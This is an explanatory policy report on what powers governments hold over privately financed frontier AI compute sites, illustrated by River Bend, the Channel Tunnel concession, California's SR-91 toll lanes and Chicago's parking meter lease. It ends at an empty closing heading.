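# What governments actually control in privately financed national AI compute projects

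## What a government can hold over a private project

A data centre is a building that houses many computers, along with the power supply, cooling and network links that support them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence need very large ones, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. A *frontier compute site* is a data centre, or a campus of them, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Private companies and their lenders pay for most of these sites, but governments announce them, lease land to them, buy from them and sometimes take a share in them. Governments also often describe them as national infrastructure.

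Calling a site national gives a government no power over it. Powers come from laws, contracts and shares, and each of these reaches some companies and misses others. Three tests pick out the powers that matter most for AI:

- *Safety* is the power to require testing of a model, or to stop its training or use.
- *Access* is the power to decide who gets computing time.
- *Security* is the power to set and inspect the protection of model weights, chips and buildings. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the main thing a thief would copy.)

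A government can pass one test without passing the others. For example, a ministry that buys a tenth of a site's computing time has some access but may have no say over what the rest is used to train.

Inspectors lack an agreed standard for checking security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank what the field most needs. It ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems, which it said still had to be developed, seventh in importance. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. But without a protocol, a contract that demands "strong security" gives an inspector little to enforce.

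### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. The technical inputs to a model are data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but compute consists of physical objects, which changes what a regulator can do.

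Large clusters are detectable. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips need more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site that size needs a grid connection, permits and a building visible in satellite images. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can unplug it and only one customer can use it at a time. A regulator who knows the number and speed of a site's chips can work out how much training the site could do in a given time.

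Few firms make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips when the paper appeared. Big developers depend less on a single supplier than that share implies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

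Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties would let regulators see who is training what, steer computing time towards some uses, and enforce rules by cutting violators off. The researchers want control over training as well as finished products, because a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware and its weights can be stolen. After a theft, regulators could not expect to find every copy.

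The case has limits, most of which the same paper sets out. Finding a data center does not reveal what runs inside it. To learn that, a government needs the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which reduces their privacy and creates a store of secrets worth stealing. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, and if training across many small sites becomes practical, watching large sites would reveal less. The most capable models keep needing more compute, so the case is stronger for them than for models at any fixed level of danger. Some risky models take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, two orders of magnitude below GPT-4. Buyers shut out of the market smuggle chips or rent them abroad. An authority able to ration compute could also abuse that control to entrench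 itself.

Governments' ability to verify where chips are and what they run remains weak. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model of how civilian governments could lose control of AI infrastructure, lists this among the field's open problems. It also identifies risks in the common proposal that cloud companies keep records and enforce rules on the state's behalf. The government may have no independent way to check those records, and a company could refuse an order to cut off a customer.

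A bigger gap for national projects is that the argument shows someone can govern compute, but not that the government hosting the site can.

### The company that owns the project

Private investors often build infrastructure through *project finance*, in which lenders are repaid from the project's own income and not from the sponsors' other assets. A bank that lends for a toll bridge, for example, is repaid only from the tolls. The sponsors set up a *project company* to own, build or run the one project and to carry its debts. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019), a manual for public authorities that sign contracts with such companies, puts debt at 70% to 95% of total cost in established markets. Shareholders lose their money before lenders lose any, and lenders accept a lower return for that protection. Lenders also scrutinise anything that might interrupt the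 project's income, so a bank may worry that a government with the power to halt a training run could stop the rent that repays the loan.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, a very large example, is owned by a joint venture. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%, with development costs of about $27 billion. Meta manages construction, then rents the whole campus back on four-year leases that it may extend. As Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) explained, this keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The deal is not pure project finance, because Meta also promised a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and certain conditions hold, and the bonds' A+ rating reflects Meta's backing. Still, a government that tried to bind Hyperion's owner would be dealing with a company that trains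 no models and belongs mostly to investment funds.

Private companies usually build or run roads and tunnels under a *concession*, a public contract that gives them the right to do so and to earn from the asset for a fixed term. For example, a firm might build a motorway, collect tolls for thirty years and then hand the road back. Because only the state can grant this right, it can attach conditions. A data centre seldom needs a concession. A company can build one once it has land, permits and a grid connection, which leaves the host government without a concession contract in which to set conditions.

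### The layers of a site

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) distinguishes a data centre's supporting infrastructure (power, cooling, network, physical security) from the hardware inside. Different companies often own the two. The paper estimates that in roughly 40% of data centres, a specialist firm runs the building and other organisations install their own machines. Those organisations may then rent the machines out over the internet, as cloud operators.

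River Bend, a campus in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, involves even more layers of companies. Its developer, Hut 8 (2025), announced a 15-year, $7.0 billion lease of 245 megawatts to Fluidstack, a cloud operator, and Google has promised to cover the lease payments. The engineering company Jacobs designs and builds the site and Vertiv supplies the equipment, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Banks expect to lend up to 90% of the cost, according to New Project Media's *Hut 8 modifies project finance terms for River Bend project*. 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center* reported that Anthropic will train and run models there.

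| Layer | At River Bend | What a condition placed here governs directly |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner or site developer | Hut 8 | Use of the land, fences, guards, water |
| Builder and equipment supplier | Jacobs, Vertiv | Construction and equipment standards |
| Financier | J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs, with Google behind the rent | Use of the loan, accounts, insurance |
| Cloud operator | Fluidstack | Who gets the machines, usage records |
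| AI developer | Anthropic | Training, testing and release of models, care of the weights |
| Chip supplier | Anthropic's suppliers include Nvidia, AMD and Google | Where chips go and who may buy them |

Suppose a public landlord had let the land to Hut 8 on condition that independent experts test every model trained there before its release. Hut 8 trains no models, so it could meet this condition only by writing the duty into Fluidstack's lease, and Fluidstack would have to write it into its contract with Anthropic. The World Bank similarly advises public authorities that, in ordinary projects, the project company must put terms into its subcontracts that recognise the authority's rights. If either agreement omits the testing duty, the landlord can sue or evict Hut 8, but the model will already be on sale and Anthropic can train the next one somewhere else.

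Some chains of contracts are shorter. At Justified Data, a campus in Kentucky, the developer TeraWulf leases directly to Anthropic, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. A landlord's condition there has to pass through one fewer contract. Some companies also have several roles. Google backs Fluidstack's rent, supplies Anthropic with chips, and holds warrants, or rights to buy shares, in TeraWulf. But a promise Google made as backer of the rent would not bind it as a chip supplier unless the contract covered both roles.

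The operator's nationality can bring in a second government, because international law lets a state claim authority over its own nationals abroad, including companies, as well as over what happens on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiled 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but 48% when weighted by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. The paper could not identify an operator for projects holding 36% of the value, so these shares are rough, but they show how easily a host state can mistake having a data centre on its territory for controlling it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes the same distinction between *legal* sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, and *operational* sovereignty, which depends on being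 able to run the site.

Vendors now sell products meant to give governments the control they lack. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. It found gains in domestic control over infrastructure and data, but it also found that the products often rearrange a government's dependence on foreign suppliers.

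### Six parts a government can play

As *lawmaker and regulator*, a government needs nobody's consent. It can make demands of every layer inside its territory, including an AI developer with which it has no contract. That reach is hard to replace for the safety test. The government's hold over a particular site is strongest before construction, when the company still needs permits, but a parliament can still pass a testing law in year ten. The government can enforce its rules with inspections, fines, court orders and the loss of a licence.

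Governments can also set legal limits on who may operate sensitive computing. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of required European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. A chip supplier's home government has some control over sites in other countries through the *export licence*, which is government permission to send controlled goods or technology to a foreign country or person.

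A *change-in-law clause* sets out who pays when new rules raise a project's costs. If parliament requires sprinklers in every hospital halfway through a thirty-year hospital contract, the health ministry may have to pay for them under the clause. The World Bank says explicitly that such clauses cannot prevent a change in law and deal only with its commercial consequences. Its sample contract also covers acts other than legislation. For example, the state may owe compensation if it builds a free road beside a private toll road.

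A government that signed a concession may therefore have to compensate the company for the cost of a new safety law, whereas a government with no contract can usually tighten the rules for a data centre at the company's expense, as it would for any other business. The *Joint Submission to the World Bank on the Draft 2019 Guidance* (2019), by IISD, Foley Hoag, OSI and Heinrich Böll Foundation, pointed to important imbalances between public and private partners in the manual's previous edition. The clauses are better evidence of what lenders expect than of what a state should concede.

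A government that is the *landlord* can put into the lease whatever the tenant will accept, such as entry for inspectors or a share of computing time. It should ask for these terms before signing, while the tenant still wants the land. Afterwards it can enforce only what the lease contains, by claiming damages or, in extreme cases, evicting the tenant. Lenders will usually have secured a chance to fix any breach first.

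A government acting as a *customer* has the most direct route to access, but only to what it buys. It makes a *purchase commitment*, a public promise to buy a project's output, such as electricity or computing time. For example, a health service might reserve 5% of a site's capacity for ten years. The government can set security rules for its own work and withhold payment if the operator breaks them. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, and regains it at renewal.

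Where a public service depends on the project, the contract may add a *step-in right*, which lets the state or the lenders take over a failing project. For example, if a prison operator loses control of a wing, the ministry can send in its own officers. The World Bank's list of grounds for state step-in includes emergencies, threats to health and safety, and national security, and the takeover may last only hours or weeks. If lenders also hold the right, they typically go first. The manual also warns that step-in may not suit a project if the authority neither has the expertise to operate it nor can hire someone who does. Few ministries could run a cluster in the middle of training a frontier model, so a step-in right over one would mostly let the state switch it off.

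A public *lender or guarantor* can attach conditions to its support, such as audits, security standards and limits on resale, but only if the project seeks that support. A *guarantee* is a public promise to pay lenders or investors if the project cannot, as when Washington guaranteed up to $12 billion of loans for the Vogtle nuclear reactors in Georgia. The government's power is greatest just before the financing closes. After that, a public lender can hold back instalments or declare a default, but a default may sink the project and leave the treasury with the loss. The risk of that loss also makes it hard to walk away from a *cost overrun*, which is the percentage by which the final cost exceeds the estimate at the decision to build, after inflation. (A £10 billion project that ends up costing £15 billion in the same prices has overrun by 50%.) At River Bend, Google's promise backs the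 lease, as a government guarantee might otherwise have done.

A *shareholder* votes, receives information and may appoint directors, and company law enforces those rights. The best time for a government to secure further protections is when the company is founded and its owners write its rules, since a minority holder can lose every later vote. A *special share* avoids this problem by giving the state a veto over named decisions, whatever the share's economic value. Britain's special share in Rolls-Royce, for instance, lets the government block a sale of the company's nuclear business. Courts can reject such vetoes. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the one Britain held in the airport operator BAA. A stake in the project company also gives the state no vote at the AI developer that rents from it. The World Bank notes that public equity gives the state a direct stake in the project's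 financial success, which is awkward for a government that may later need to shut the project down.

A government has the least leverage as a *political sponsor*. An *endorsement* is public political backing without public money or a binding contract, as at the White House announcement of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025. The sponsor can ask for anything, and is most persuasive before the announcement, while the company still wants the publicity, but the company has no obligation to deliver. If it doesn't, the sponsor can withdraw its praise. It can also use its power over permits or export licences, but then it is acting as a regulator again.

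Most of these positions weaken over time. *Lock-in* is the point at which leaving or changing a project would cost a government so much that it continues on poor terms. Contracts can make this happen sooner. The World Bank describes a market practice in which an authority that ends a contract by choice compensates the private side as if the contract had run its full term. Under that practice, a health ministry that left a thirty-year hospital deal in year five would have to repay the debt and the shareholders' investment, and pay the returns shareholders had forecast but not yet earned. Income from a project can also lock a government in, even without such a clause. According to 10/12 Industry Report, West Feliciana Parish expects $90 million a year in lease payments from River Bend. If the parish budgets for that money, it will be reluctant to do anything that would close the site.

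## The Channel Tunnel

The Channel Tunnel is a railway tunnel, about 50 kilometres long, between Kent in England and the Pas-de-Calais in northern France. It opened in 1994 and carries through trains as well as shuttles for cars and lorries. The British and French governments invited bids for a crossing, chose the winner and signed a treaty to permit it, but refused to pay for it. That makes it the closest older parallel to a privately financed national AI campus. Because the project went badly for its investors, it also shows what happens to a government's safety powers when the company subject to them runs out of money.

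### The treaty and the concession

Britain and France signed the Treaty of Canterbury on 12 February 1986. In its first article, reprinted in the UK government's *Construction and Operation by Private Concessionaires of a Channel Fixed Link* (1992), they agreed to let private companies build and run the crossing without government funds or government guarantees. A month later they signed a concession with two companies, the Channel Tunnel Group and France-Manche, which together operate as Eurotunnel. The UK government's *The Channel Fixed Link Concession Agreement* (1986) contains the terms, with later amendments.

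Eurotunnel got the right to build the tunnel, run it and charge for its use. In exchange, it accepted the project's risks, "regardless of whatever hazards may be encountered". To make clear that they did not guarantee the debt, the governments required Eurotunnel to tell investors prominently, whenever it raised money, that neither government vouched for the plan or the forecasts. Before starting on the permanent undersea tunnels, Eurotunnel also had to prove that it had secured enough money to finish and that its financing terms required work to stop if the money proved insufficient. This reduced the risk that the governments would inherit an unfinished tunnel.

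The states kept the land. The French part is public property, and on the English side the transport minister holds the freehold and leases the land to the company. When the concession ends, the states receive, without payment, the tunnel and the equipment needed to run it.

Eurotunnel also wanted protection from competitors. The governments promised not to help anyone open another fixed crossing before the end of 2020, though from 2010 they could invite bids for a road link if they had failed to agree on one with Eurotunnel. They also promised that no public money or guarantee would finance a rival link at any time during the concession.

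Eurotunnel invoked that promise in an arbitration it began in 2003. SNCF, the French state railway, had put new capital into a struggling ferry company called SeaFrance, and Eurotunnel claimed £428.4 million from the governments. The tribunal rejected the whole claim in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2007), because the promise concerned a second tunnel or bridge, not a ferry service. Eurotunnel pointed out that the governments' invitation to bidders had promised equal treatment with ferries. The tribunal answered that the contract did not repeat this promise, and that the bidders must have known the contract would settle their rights. By the same reasoning, a government may be unable to enforce what an AI company said at a launch event if the contract does not repeat it.

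The governments gave up nearly all control over access. Eurotunnel sets its own fares, and price-control laws do not apply to them. It must publish its fares and may not discriminate between users without a commercial reason, but neither government can reserve trains for its own purposes without paying. Two publicly owned railways, British Rail and SNCF, did secure access as customers under the Railway Usage Contract, which Eurotunnel's parent company, Getlink (2013), has published. They agreed to pay a minimum charge in the early years even if they ran few trains. This was in effect a public-sector purchase commitment, although the project's founding treaty banned public guarantees.

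Public money also paid for infrastructure around the tunnel. British Rail spent about US$1.9 billion on related works, according to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling. Britain later supported a high-speed line from the tunnel to London, partly by guaranteeing bonds. The National Audit Office's *The Channel Tunnel Rail Link* (2001) warned that the line exposed taxpayers to open-ended financial risks. A government that refuses to subsidise a data centre could end up in a similar position by paying for its power lines.

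### Safety control without a stake

The treaty created an Intergovernmental Commission to supervise construction and operation for both states, and a Safety Authority under it. According to the Channel Tunnel Intergovernmental Commission's *Intergovernmental Commission (IGC)*, the head of the British team on the Safety Authority automatically sits on the commission. Departments such as Transport and the Home Office can supply up to five other British members. The commission acts only when the heads of both national delegations agree, so each country has a veto. The governments kept a few decisions for themselves, including whether to change or terminate the concession.

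Eurotunnel pays for its own supervision. The agreement set the bill for both bodies at 3 million ecus a year in 1986 values (the ecu was the accounting currency that preceded the euro). The powers this paid for ran from the first drawings to the daily operation of the trains:

| Stage | What the states could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Object to outline designs | 15 days, and only on safety, defence, security, the environment or departure from the agreed specification |
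| Construction | Enter any part of the site, demand reports on progress and funds | Inspectors must disrupt the work as little as possible |
| Opening | Inspect the finished works and authorise opening | Must authorise at once if the works comply |
| Operation | Approve operating rules, give binding directions, draft regulations | Must consider the company's reasonable commercial aims |
| Breach | Fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 ecus a day | Company first gets at least 30 days to fix the problem |
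| Stoppage | Order a halt for any reason | Compensation, depending on the reason |

The states could change the project most, and at the least cost to anyone, at the design stage. Eurotunnel had to send the commission its outline designs, and could start the works they covered if the commission did not respond within 15 days. The commission had a month to respond to changes to the tunnel's basic characteristics or construction codes. Eurotunnel could ask an independent project manager, whom it appointed and paid, to review an objection, but the manager could not overrule the commission. If the manager sided with Eurotunnel and nobody found a compromise within another 15 days, the objection still stood.

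So the states had final say on safety only if they had engineers ready to read drawings at once. A government that wrote the same clause for a frontier compute site but hired nobody who could assess an AI model would approve everything by default.

Once an inspection showed that the works met the binding requirements, the commission had to let the tunnel open. It could not delay opening to secure lower fares. Eurotunnel also needed the commission's consent before using the tunnel for anything else, such as transmitting electricity. A similar rule for data centres might require consent before a tenant that rents out ordinary cloud services starts training frontier models.

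Either government can order Eurotunnel to stop building or running trains. Whether the government owes compensation depends on why it gave the order. It owes nothing if the company has broken the agreement, or if the cause is an event such as a war or natural disaster. The treaty has a separate rule on compensation for national defence. In other cases the government pays for the company's loss, including lost profit, except for the first hour of each stoppage, up to 12 hours a year. For example, if new research raised doubts about tunnel fires and a government closed the tunnel for a week, although Eurotunnel had complied with every rule, the government would probably owe a week's profit.

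This arrangement has the advantage that the states can stop something dangerous without first settling a dispute over money, because the company must obey before it can claim compensation. But a finance ministry that expects a large bill may still press the safety regulator to wait.

The agreement also required Eurotunnel to obey the laws in force "from time to time". Either parliament could therefore pass a new safety law twenty years into the concession and bind the company without renegotiating. The agreement divided the cost of complying with security, fire and emergency-service rules between the company and public authorities according to each country's normal practice. It also required equal treatment with comparable forms of transport.

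### What it cost and who paid

Published figures for the tunnel's cost vary widely. McGraw Hill's *Overoptimism and cost overruns*, a textbook chapter, puts construction at £4.7 billion, more than 80% above early estimates. GI Hub's *The Channel Tunnel*, a case study from an infrastructure body founded by the G20, gives a cost of £9.5 billion against an estimate of £4.8 billion. It also reports an 80% overrun, although its totals imply nearly 100%. The arbitral tribunal counted more than £10 billion of loans and share capital. The totals probably differ in whether they include inflation and financing. The 80% figure is probably the closest to an inflation-adjusted overrun, and it is well above the average for either tunnels or railways.

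It is unclear how much of that came from the states' safety demands. GI Hub attributes part of the overrun to design changes made for safety but doesn't give their cost separately. TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel hindsight*, written in February 1993 while work was still under way, describes it as very difficult to pinpoint where the overrun had occurred. A government planning a similar project should therefore distrust any precise figure for what safety regulation added to the cost.

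The contract is clearer about who had to pay first. Eurotunnel had agreed to build at its own risk, and the clause on design objections gave it no compensation for a redesign, so its shareholders and lenders had to pay. Its best legal argument against an expensive demand relied on a clause that required the governments and the commission to consider its commercial aims, "including the avoidance of unnecessary costs and delays". To win on that basis, Eurotunnel would have had to show that a safety change was unnecessary.

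The traffic forecasts were worse than the cost estimates. Anguera (2006) evaluated the project in *The Channel Tunnel* after about ten years of operation and found that forecasters had greatly overestimated cross-Channel passenger and freight traffic. They had predicted the tunnel's market share accurately, but Eurotunnel won that share only through a price war with the ferries. It therefore had fewer customers than expected, and they paid less. According to *Tunnels and Tunnelling*, the forecasts were generally two to three times actual traffic, and passenger numbers peaked at 18.4 million in 1998.

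Anguera concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel. Travellers gained a lot, but mostly from lower fares, and those gains came at the expense of the ferry and tunnel owners. The ban on public funds protected the two treasuries, since private investors took most of the tunnel's losses.

Those losses led to years of trouble with lenders. Eurotunnel suspended interest payments on its junior debt (the loans that rank behind others for repayment) in September 1995. Creditors exchanged part of what it owed them for shares in a restructuring completed in 1998, but this was not enough. Shareholders voted out the management in 2004. The railways' minimum payments were due to end in November 2006, and repayment of junior debt was due to begin in 2007. Eurotunnel sought court protection from its creditors in 2006, and a second restructuring the next year cut its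 debt by more than half.

The governments could not lend Eurotunnel money without breaking their own treaty, but they could extend its concession. The original concession ran for 55 years. The governments added ten years in 1994, and in February 1998, as the first restructuring was being finished, they agreed to extend the total to 99 years, so the concession now ends in 2086. A longer concession gives investors more years of income, which makes the company worth more today. It costs the treasuries nothing at first, but they wait longer to receive a working tunnel for free.

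In return for the second extension, Eurotunnel must pay the states 59% of its pre-tax profits from 2052, when the extension begins. This share includes the corporation tax it would owe anyway, so on a profit of £100 million with a tax rate of 25%, it would pay £25 million in tax and another £34 million. Eurotunnel can avoid this by giving notice before the end of July 2051 that it wants the concession to end at 65 years.

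It is harder to establish why the governments granted the 1994 extension. The summary in the Department for Transport's *The Channel fixed link* identifies the clause that changed but gives no reason. It is not evidence that the governments granted the ten years in return for the dropping of claims over safety changes.

### The migrants at Sangatte

The most instructive dispute concerned security. In September 1999 the prefect of the Pas-de-Calais, the French state's local representative, requisitioned a disused Eurotunnel factory at Sangatte, about 2.5 kilometres from the tunnel entrance, as a hostel for migrants. The French government paid for it and the Red Cross ran it. By the end of 2001 it housed up to 2,000 people at a time, and many of them broke into the terminal at night to hide on trains to Britain. In September 2000 Eurotunnel had made its first written request for France to close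 the hostel. In July 2002 the British and French governments agreed to close it, and it shut that December.

Eurotunnel claimed about £30 million. Its 2004 estimate was £17 million for extra security and £13 million in lost revenue (Getlink, 2019). Britain had also charged the company for detaining and deporting some of the migrants who got through.

The governments' main defence was that Eurotunnel had accepted every risk. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal disagreed, because a government's promises would be worthless if the company also accepted the risk of the government breaking them.

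Eurotunnel's first arguments failed too. It relied on the governments' promises not to interfere with its business or interrupt the trains, but the migrants were not acting for either government and, the tribunal wrote, "wanted the Fixed Link to operate, but with them on board".

The winning claim rested on a more general promise by the governments to take the steps necessary for the tunnel's operation. The English text required them to take those steps, but the French could mean that they only had to try to coordinate. The tribunal chose the stronger reading, partly because the treaty supported it in both languages.

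It then looked at who was able to act. Eurotunnel could build fences and hire guards, but it had no police powers over the surrounding countryside. The states had kept overriding powers over safety and security, so they had to take any necessary measure that only a public authority could take. They had some discretion over what counted as necessary, and opening the hostel fell within it, since France had to house people who were sleeping in the streets of Calais. But after September 2000 the break-ins grew until Eurotunnel faced them almost every night, and the commission kept telling the company that it was responsible for security. When the governments did cooperate in 2002, the problem largely went away, which made it hard to argue that they could have done nothing earlier.

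Britain argued that it could not police French soil. The majority still held it liable, because both states shared responsibility for the tunnel's security and had acted through a joint commission that failed. Millett (2007), the arbitrator appointed by Britain, dissented on this point in *Euro Tunnel Treaty Arbitration*. He thought Britain was not liable for the break-ins beyond the removal costs it had charged Eurotunnel. His view has some force, since Britain had no police where the break-ins started. But a joint regulator would give the company very little protection if each government could avoid liability by blaming the other.

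France agreed in April 2008 to pay Eurotunnel €24 million of the €53 million the company had sought from it, according to Expatica's *France to compensate Eurotunnel for migrant break-ins* (2008). Britain paid €8 million, as Getlink (2010) reported. The combined €32 million was tiny compared with the billions Eurotunnel owed its lenders.

The tribunal could do this because the states had agreed in advance to binding arbitration with no appeal. They had also agreed that disputes over their special defence arrangements would stay between the two governments. A host government worried about spies or sabotage at a compute site might want a similar exception, and investors would want to know what it covered.

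### Did the powers survive?

After Eurotunnel's two restructurings and a change of management, the states still had the legal power to inspect the tunnel, approve its operating rules and stop the trains. One reason is that the duties belonged to whoever held the concession. If Eurotunnel defaulted, its lenders could replace it with their own companies, but those companies would take on all of its obligations to the governments. The commission's authority also came from a treaty, which no creditor could renegotiate.

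This does not prove that the commission used its powers as firmly when Eurotunnel was close to collapse. It had a duty to consider the company's costs, and both governments wanted the tunnel to stay open, so it might well have accepted a cheaper fix.

Britain and France had to pay compensation for Sangatte because they failed to use their security powers, and the 1998 extension of the concession fits the debt crisis better than any quarrel over safety. Neither is good evidence that the two governments kept control of safety by paying compensation and granting longer concessions. A government that copies the arrangement should worry less about being sued for inspecting too much than about promising to do whatever a site needs and then leaving the company's guards to deal with an attack on it.

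Eurotunnel has also sued over decisions unrelated to its safety rules. In January 2019 it challenged the British government's contracts for extra ferry capacity in case of a no-deal Brexit. According to the National Audit Office (2019), the government settled for £33 million within weeks. This time it attached conditions to the money. The UK government's *Eurotunnel obligations under government settlement agreement* barred the company from spending it on new trains, among other things.

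Two features of the tunnel would be hard to reproduce at a frontier compute site. Eurotunnel both held the concession and ran the tunnel, so the commission's rules applied directly to the company whose trains posed the fire risk. At River Bend, the Louisiana campus, a similar commission would have a contract with Hut 8, but Anthropic would train the models. The two states also controlled both ends of the only route, so Eurotunnel could not build the same tunnel in another country and had to either accept their safety terms or abandon the project.

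## Two American concessions that limited public policy

Eurotunnel's contract protected it from a rival crossing but left both countries free to pass new safety laws. Other governments have given up more control. California agreed not to widen a congested freeway, and Chicago agreed to pay a private company whenever the city removes a parking meter or closes a metered street for too long.

### The toll lanes on State Route 91

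State Route 91 carries commuters between Riverside County and Orange County in southern California. In 1989 the state legislature approved four privately financed road projects, and the California Private Transportation Company (CPTC) built ten miles of toll lanes along the freeway under this scheme. The lanes opened in December 1995. According to the Federal Highway Administration, CPTC gave ownership of the lanes to Caltrans, the state's transport department, in return for the right to operate them for 35 years. CPTC controlled the tolls, but the contract capped its rate of return.

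Drivers pay for a fast lane only when the free lanes are slow, so the contract included a non-compete clause that barred Caltrans from adding capacity to them. The Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Set to Buy Tollway Along 91* explained that the state had little money for roads when it agreed to this, and private operators argued that better freeways would take their customers.

Traffic grew to about 240,000 cars a day, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee later called the congestion in the free lanes "intolerable". In 1999 Caltrans planned to add merging lanes, citing safety, but dropped the plan after CPTC sued. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Opening Up the 91 Freeway* described the company as able to veto improvements. *Win-Win Approach for 91 Freeway*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours private roads, described the restriction more mildly, saying Caltrans could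 add lanes if it compensated CPTC. The distinction made little difference to commuters, because Caltrans didn't build the lanes.

The Orange County Transportation Authority (OCTA), a local agency, agreed in April 2002 to buy CPTC's rights for $207.5 million, and the sale closed in January 2003, after the legislature had passed a law to allow it. OCTA paid $72.5 million in cash and took over $135 million of bonds. It had to buy a business to restore the state's freedom to widen a state road, so the price covered a working toll road with an income as well as release from the clause.

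OCTA then made the toll lanes free at most times for cars carrying at least three people, and Caltrans added a free lane in each direction, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The clause also hurt other investors, because the law that allowed the buyout banned Caltrans from signing new private toll-road agreements from 2003.

### Chicago's parking meters

In December 2008 Chicago, short of money, leased its 36,000 parking meters for 75 years to Chicago Parking Meters LLC (CPM), a company created by the bank Morgan Stanley, for $1.157 billion. The city administration revealed the terms on 2 December and the council approved them 40 to 5 two days later, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters*. Peltin recounts in the law review article *Parking Meters* that many council members privately admitted they still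 didn't understand the deal. Their briefing had warned them that cutting meters, rates or hours could lead to a payment, but they had only two days to work out how large it might be.

The city kept the legal power to decide where meters go, what they charge and when they operate. The City of Chicago (2009) relied on this when critics accused it of giving away the power to set rates. The defence was accurate, but it omitted what using these powers could cost the city. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Description of City’s Reserved Powers Under the Parking Meter Concession* (2012) listed the powers together with the conditions on using them.

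The City of Chicago's *Amended and Restated Chicago Metered Parking System Concession Agreement* (2013), which contains the current terms, allows the city to close each metered space without charge on 8% of days downtown and 4% elsewhere, or about 29 and 15 days a year. Closures for roadworks, bad weather and emergency parking bans all count toward these limits. Beyond them, the city pays for the lost revenue.

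Permanent changes go into a separate calculation called the *true-up*. Each quarter, the city compares what the meters are worth under its current rules with a benchmark. If it has removed spaces or shortened hours, and the value has fallen to 97% of the benchmark, it owes 3% of what the system would earn in a year at full service. It pays this in quarterly instalments.

The lease's own figures provide an example. In March 2013 the meters' value was $4.5 million a year below the benchmark, and the inflation adjustment for that year was zero. If the city changed nothing else that quarter, it owed:

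¼ × $4.5 million = $1.125 million

Any charge for closures was additional. The true-up can also favour the city, if the city adds spaces or raises rates enough to exceed the benchmark. The city then gets a credit against later bills, which CPM doesn't have to pay out during the lease. Any credit left when the lease ends in 2084 lapses.

Even small changes are expensive. A council member who wanted to return 270 meters to their old schedule learned that it would cost the city $608,753 over three years, or about $750 per meter per year. DNAinfo (2017) reported that the city's total true-up bill rose from under $6,000 in 2009 to $14 million in 2011 and reached $20 million for 2018. To offset such bills, the city installed 752 more meters in 2016 and kept 85% of their revenue.

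The lease limits other decisions too. If the city sets a parking fine below ten times the hourly rate, the formula values the space 10% lower and the city makes up the difference. The city must also compensate CPM if it allows certain new public car parks on city land within a mile of the meters, unless those car parks charge at least three times as much as the meters.

### Disabled drivers and the pandemic

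Illinois law used to let drivers with disabled permits park free at meters for as long as they liked, and CPM charged the city for the lost revenue. According to the Civic Federation's *Chicago Parking Meter Lease Agreement Pending City Council Approval*, an arbitration panel put the cost of settling at $12.0 million plus outstanding claims for 2011 and 2012, which totalled $42.9 million. The city then worked with state legislators to narrow the benefit. It may have had good reasons to do so anyway, since some drivers abused the permits, but the lease gave it a financial reason to reduce free parking for disabled people.

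In March 2020 the mayor announced that the city would issue parking tickets only for safety reasons while residents stayed at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. CPM claimed compensation. WTTW News' *Pay $15.5M to Parking Meter Firm to Resolve Claim City Violated Deal* reports that city lawyers recommended paying $15.5 million. The settlement also covered a broader claim about weak enforcement and a dispute over sharing revenue, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago could pay $15.5M in parking meter settlement*. The amount was less than 5% of CPM's first demand, which must have exceeded $310 million. The city still spent years in litigation and promised a year of stricter parking enforcement.

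The city also turned parking spaces into outdoor dining areas that summer. Peltin reports an estimated cost of $58,462 for a few blocks of one district between June and November. A large city can afford that for a few months, but he argues that Chicago probably could not afford permanent dining areas citywide. Indianapolis negotiated a much better meter deal, which earns the city millions of dollars a year, but permanently removing one meter there would still cost an estimated $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the location.

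### The price of getting out

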